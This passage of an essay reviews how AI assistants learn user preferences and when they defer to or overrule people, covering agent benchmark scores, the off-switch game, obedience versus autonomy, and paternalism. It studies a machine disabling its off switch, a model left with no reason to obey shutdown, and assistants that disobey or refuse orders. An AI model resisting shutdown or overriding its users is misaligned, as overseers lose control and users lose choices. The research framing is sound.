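| Triggered by a fact | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Every model satisfied all the preferences in fewer than 30% of the tasks. The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. The paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind throughout, but in travel, three of the five models did worse on impossible ones. Triggered preferences may be easier in travel because the agent has only about 14 options of each type to search, compared with more than a million products in the shop.

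In a second version of the test, each agent had to declare before every step whether it was still uncertain about the user's preferences. This didn't consistently help. On travel tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent about 7.5 messages per task instead of 4.5, but its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked so much that it finished only 57% of its travel tasks, down from 100%.

This is less surprising for triggered preferences, because neither the agent nor the user knows that anything is missing. The agent would do better to mention that a flight has no luggage allowance than to ask whether the user has other requirements. The simulated users probably reveal these preferences less readily than real users would, since they ignore general questions about them, whereas a real traveller might remember her suitcase when asked what she is taking.

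Developers have since released newer models than those in either benchmark, so these scores don't show what the best current assistants can do. *ACCORD* acknowledges that better scores with simulated users wouldn't necessarily mean happier real users.

### When an answer would help

A home assistant might estimate a 60% chance that someone wants the blinds closed because she closed them on 6 of the last 10 sunny afternoons, or on 600 of the last 1,000. With only 10 afternoons to go on, a few questions could change the estimate a lot. After 1,000, another question about her general preference would add almost nothing, but it might still help to ask whether she is working at her screen right now.

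*Vision* proposes that an assistant choose its questions according to what it doesn't know. If its estimate comes mostly from other people's behaviour, it should ask about the user's usual preference. If it knows the user's habits but not their present situation, it should ask about the situation. If a sensor is faulty, the assistant may do better to wait. The paper also suggests letting people limit how often the assistant may ask. The assistant would then have to save its questions for decisions where a wrong guess would matter. *Vision* reports no experiments, and the agents in *ACCORD* show that telling an AI to consider its uncertainty doesn't ensure that it asks good questions.

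### When choices and instructions conflict

Choices are most informative about trade-offs a person makes often but finds hard to describe. Hard choices reveal more than easy ones because almost everybody makes the easy ones the same way, so even a long log of easy choices may reveal little about a particular person.

Instructions are better for limits and rare events. A diner can state a serious peanut allergy in a few words, but her past orders would show only that she has never ordered peanuts, which is also true of people who don't like them. Ellis and Huang's lotteries contained nothing like an allergy, and the new choices closely resembled the old ones, so their study probably understates how useful instructions can be. But when people give instructions, they often leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In one of Ellis and Huang's examples, a traveller asks an AI to buy the cheapest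 flight and gets a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover.

Conversation is most useful when a person lacks the facts she needs to form a preference. It also gives the assistant the most influence over her answer, because the assistant decides which facts and examples she sees.

Ellis and Huang studied what an AI does when the choices and instructions it has been given point to different answers. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang link the difference to how the companies train their models, but didn't test this explanation.

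With Claude, the prediction from a person's choices and the prediction from their instructions conflicted on 25% of questions. Each question had only two options, so exactly one prediction was right in each conflict. Since choices were right three percentage points more often overall, they must have been right in about 56% of conflicts. When the two predictions agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. An assistant should therefore be fairly confident when a person's choices and instructions agree, but it has little reason to always trust one over the other when they don't.

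The assistant could act on its own when they agree and ask her when they don't. If her answers always matched what she would have chosen, this would raise its accuracy from 74% to 85%. But she would have to make about three of the 13 decisions herself, which is worthwhile for flights but probably not for songs. If an instruction forbids something, the assistant should obey it until she answers, since doing what she has forbidden may do more harm than missing an opportunity.

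The assistant should ask her about a specific case where her choices and instructions lead to different decisions, rather than ask which of them to trust, since she may not know. Suppose the person who said she wanted money has turned down two better-paid jobs. The assistant could describe another job that pays 20% more but takes up her evenings, and ask whether she would accept it and why. She may say she values her evenings more than the money, which her instruction left out. Or she may say she would take the job, and that she turned down the other two only because they were in another city.

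## When should an assistant follow a choice that may be a mistake?

After asking a person what she wants, an assistant must still decide whether to act on her answer, which may be wrong. Suppose an assistant could move a traveller to an earlier flight. It estimates a 60% chance that the change would suit her (worth +1 to her) and a 40% chance that it would be a nuisance (worth −1). It can change the flight without asking, leave the booking alone, or propose the change and do whatever she says.

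### The value of deferring

Changing the flight without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and leaving the booking alone is worth 0. If she judges correctly with probability p, she approves a good change with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. Deferring to her is therefore worth

0.6 × p − 0.4 × (1 − p) = p − 0.4

Acting without her is worth 0.2, so deferring to her is better when p, the probability that she is right, is above 0.6. If she is right 80% of the time, deferring is worth 0.4. If she is right only 55% of the time, it is worth 0.15, and the assistant would do better to act without asking her.

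The threshold is 0.6 because that is how often the assistant's own best guess is right. When a good change gains as much as a bad one loses, the better judge should decide. When the stakes are unequal, call the gain G, the loss L, and the assistant's probability that the change is good g. Deferring then beats acting if

p / (1 − p) > (g × G) / ((1 − g) × L)

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a change would help the user, but a bad change would harm her ten times as much as a good one would help. It should still ask her and follow her answer if she judges such changes correctly more than about 66% of the time. If the harm and benefit were equal, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

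Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow her accuracy to differ between good and bad proposals. This difference matters for confirmation buttons, because someone who taps "yes" to everything approves all the good changes and all the bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth 0.2, the same as not asking. (The last term of the paper's main theorem has the wrong probability, but the last line of the proof has the right one.)

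### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, state the problem in general. In their game, a person can switch a machine off, but the machine can act before she has the chance, for example by disabling the switch. Let U be the value of the action to her, which the machine knows only roughly, and π(U) the probability that she lets it go ahead. The machine's incentive to defer is

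E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over what U might be. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of acting or doing nothing, whichever is better. For the flight, the incentive is p − 0.6.

If the person never makes mistakes, the incentive to defer is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad for her. A traveller with p = 1 would stop every bad change and allow every good one, so the incentive is 0.4. But an assistant that is certain what is best for her has no reason to defer if she might get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

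For cases in between, they assume that she approves with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), the Plackett–Luce rule for two options. If β is 3, she judges the flight change correctly 58% of the time, so the assistant shouldn't ask. If both outcomes mattered five times as much to her, she would be right 84% of the time, so the assistant should ask. This is reassuring if people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but they can also be badly wrong about important choices, such as which pension to choose.

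When the assistant's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules its best guess)

The slope measures how quickly her approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. When μ and β are both 1, deferring is worth about 0.13 less than acting if σ is 1, but about 0.21 more if σ is 2. So an assistant that is less sure what she wants has more reason to defer, even to someone who makes mistakes.

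A designer could make an assistant defer more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this would also make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The opposite error, deferring too little, may be easier to make. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. Assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but one that kept only its best estimate never did, although its data were just as noisy.

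If answering a question lowers the traveller's payoff by 0.1, she has to be right more than 70% of the time for the question to be worthwhile. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that when the assistant and the person each have information the other lacks, the assistant may have no reason to defer, even if the person is perfectly rational.

### Inferring what she wants instead of obeying

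An assistant that receives many orders can use the earlier ones to judge the latest. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare an assistant that always obeys with one that estimates the person's preferences from all her orders and then does what seems best for her. They call the difference between the two assistants' average rewards the autonomy advantage.

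"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible assistant with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order. The gain comes from disobeying, since the assistant eventually learns to follow orders only when they are the best ones. The noisier the person's orders are, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but it takes longer to appear because the orders reveal less about what the person wants.

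In the simulations, the person chose among ten actions in each round. Each action had ten features, and her preferences were a set of random weights on those features. Her orders followed the noisy rule above with β = 2. The assistant estimated her preferences as the weights that made her past orders most likely. It obeyed almost every order at first, became less obedient as it learned, and eventually gained nearly all it could from correcting her mistakes. Misjudging how noisy her orders were did not change its actions.

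Leaving out features that the person cared about did much more harm than including irrelevant ones. With features missing, the simulated assistant disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. Suppose someone orders coffee from an expensive shop because her brother owns it. An assistant that tracks only price and flavour will treat her order as a mistake and buy from a cheaper shop. Irrelevant features made the simulated assistant more obedient, but it still eventually reached the full advantage over simply following orders.

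Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model allows. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the assistant goes on obeying. In the simulations, this version did better than the original when the model was missing features and equally well when it wasn't.

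The flight calculation has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the change suits her at 90%, but the true figure is 60%, and she is right 80% of the time. By the assistant's estimate, acting is worth 0.8 and deferring 0.7, so it acts. At the true figure, acting is worth only 0.2 and deferring 0.4. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives a more serious case, in which an error in a system's model of human values can leave it with no reason to obey a command to shut down. The paper concludes that learning people's values can't replace a working shutdown button.

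### Who decides that it was a mistake?

The calculation also needs a value for p, which can't be estimated from behaviour alone because behaviour doesn't show which choices were errors. Critics of paternalism think that in many cases the person made no error.

Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, describes entering a shop on a hot day and seeing a cabinet of chilled, sweet drinks. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, and after some hesitation he buys one. If the shop had put the drinks on a lower shelf, he wouldn't have bought one. His preference is unstable, but he values being free to act on it, and he still does after thinking it over.

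He then considers a harder case, in which this freedom costs money. Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11 that has a 1% chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. When he is in a bad mood, he likes risk and thinks the ticket is worth more than £11, but in a good mood he thinks it is worth less than £9. His mood at each stage is random. If he buys the ticket in a bad mood and then cheers up, he sells it at a £2 loss. The table shows each version of Joe's expected gain in utility when he is in a bad mood and about to choose.

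| What Joe may do | Value by his bad-mood preferences | Value by his good-mood preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, and sell later | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Buy, but not sell | 2 | −2 |
| Not buy | 0 | 0 |

Neither Joe ranks full freedom first, and neither does any weighted average of the two columns. An economist trying to satisfy Joe's preferences would therefore take away one of his options. Sugden thinks this treats Joe as two people who get in each other's way, when one continuing Joe wanted to buy when he bought and wanted to sell when he sold. If what Joe values is the opportunity to do what he wants when he wants it, full freedom is best for him.

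If Sugden is right about the drink, an assistant can't calculate how likely the person is to choose correctly, because neither choice is correct. Sugden does allow exceptions. Someone who knows that alcohol impairs his judgement might support laws that stop him from making serious decisions while drunk. He has then rejected the preference in advance, so nobody else has to call it a mistake.

In *On choice inconsistency*, Oliver (2024) argues that an outsider who sees two conflicting choices usually can't tell which one is wrong. A pensioner may wish she had saved more when she was young, but perhaps she has forgotten how much she enjoyed spending the money. Oliver also notes that when Lichtenstein explained preference reversals to people who had made them, most didn't want to change their answers. This is fairly good evidence that they didn't think they had made a mistake, though people in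 the choice-blindness experiments also stood by choices they hadn't made.

Like Bernheim and Rangel, Oliver would still correct plain misunderstandings. If a British shop orders shoes without realising that the manufacturer uses American sizes, its order doesn't show what it wants. An assistant that notices the mistake should point it out.

#### The reply from libertarian paternalism

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, reply that people's preferences are often so poorly formed that defaults and wording will influence them whatever anyone does. They conclude that institutions should steer people towards what is good for them, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Their later definition of a nudge, quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), requires that it forbid nothing and be "easy and cheap to avoid".

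They are right that a curator can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't settle which option the curator should put first, and Sugden objects to anyone claiming to know. The freedom to opt out is a better answer because it limits the damage when the curator is wrong, though it can also reduce the benefit when the curator is right. If Alice's map app hides her second-best route but lets her bring it back with a tap, she may tap on exactly the mornings when she mistakes it for the best one.

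*Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that AI "choice engines" could save people money and time by making up for missing information and behavioural biases. Sunstein wants them to be highly personalised and to leave people a great deal of freedom, and he warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit the same biases. *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's response to his 2026 paper *Liberal AI*, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works". Liberals such as Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because people know their own circumstances best, and a good enough AI would undermine that defence.

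In the flight calculation, the accuracy a person needs before the assistant should defer to her rises as the assistant's guesses improve, until only someone who never makes mistakes would qualify. Anyone who thinks she should still have the final say needs a reason that doesn't depend on her being the better judge. Sugden provides one by arguing that the opportunity to choose is valuable in itself.

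### Between obeying and overriding

An assistant often has better options than obeying or overruling someone. The next table uses the flight example again, with a traveller who is right 70% of the time. The effects of the warning, the delay and the chance to undo are illustrative assumptions.

| What the assistant does | Average value to her |
|---|---|
| Changes the flight without asking | 0.20 |
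| Follows her answer | 0.30 |
| Waits a day, after which she is right 80% of the time but the seat has gone one time in five | 0.32 |
| Asks three times and follows the majority, if her errors are independent | 0.38 |
| Follows her answer, and she can undo a bad change at a cost of 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Warns her of something she had missed, so that she is right 85% of the time | 0.45 |

Asking a user again helps only if her errors are random. If she has misread the departure time, she will probably give the same answer each time. The questions can also be an imposition, because making people choose when they would rather not also overrides what they want, as Sunstein (2014) points out in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*.

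A warning is more useful when the person lacks a fact. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers an assistant that manages a person's brain data and distrusts a company she wants to share it with. The assistant could explain the risk or suggest a less invasive option rather than refuse, then go ahead if she shows that she understands. This seems a good rule as long as the assistant accepts that she can understand the risk and still disagree. If it treats agreement with its advice as the only proof of understanding, the warning has the same effect as a refusal.

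A delay makes sense when the user is in a temporary state such as anger or drunkenness, particularly if they asked for it in advance. It wouldn't improve Joe's judgement, because his mood tomorrow will be no better a guide than his mood today. A delay can also amount to refusing without saying so, if the offer expires in the meantime.

**Keeping actions reversible** makes it safer to follow a choice that may be a mistake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds this into an assistant's objective by penalising any first move that permanently removes future options. But reversibility also gives the assistant less reason to ask first. If the traveller always notices a bad change and can undo it at a loss of 0.2, changing the flight without asking is worth 0.52, which is more than following her answer is worth. If she never notices, changing it without asking is worth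 only 0.2. An assistant that relies on people to undo its mistakes therefore has to tell them what it has done.

Narrowing the options a user sees can prevent a mistake, but she may never know that she had another option. That makes it harder for her to object than if the assistant had warned her. Narrowing the options is easiest to justify when she can ask for the full list, or when the assistant leaves out only options that are worse for her in every respect.

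Writers on chatbots have begun to consider how these measures should work in conversation. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that a chatbot should be a fiduciary, with a duty to put the user's interests first, like a lawyer or trustee. It discusses a user who asks for tips on the best vape. A strict fiduciary might refuse because vaping is bad for her health, but the paper favors an adviser that respects her decisions over one that acts as a moral authority. *Positive Alignment* (2026) considers when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should decide what flourishing is.

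A chatbot can also hold back by returning the decision to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of language models can disempower people, lists several ways to do this, such as asking the user what matters most to her, saying that the choice is hers, or declining to decide for her. These responses suit someone who is about to hand over a decision she could make well herself, but they do little for someone who wants advice because she doesn't know enough to choose. The person asking about vapes may already know the risks and want only an answer. An assistant could mention the health risk once and then answer her question. If she asks again next week, it shouldn't repeat the warning unless it has something new to add.
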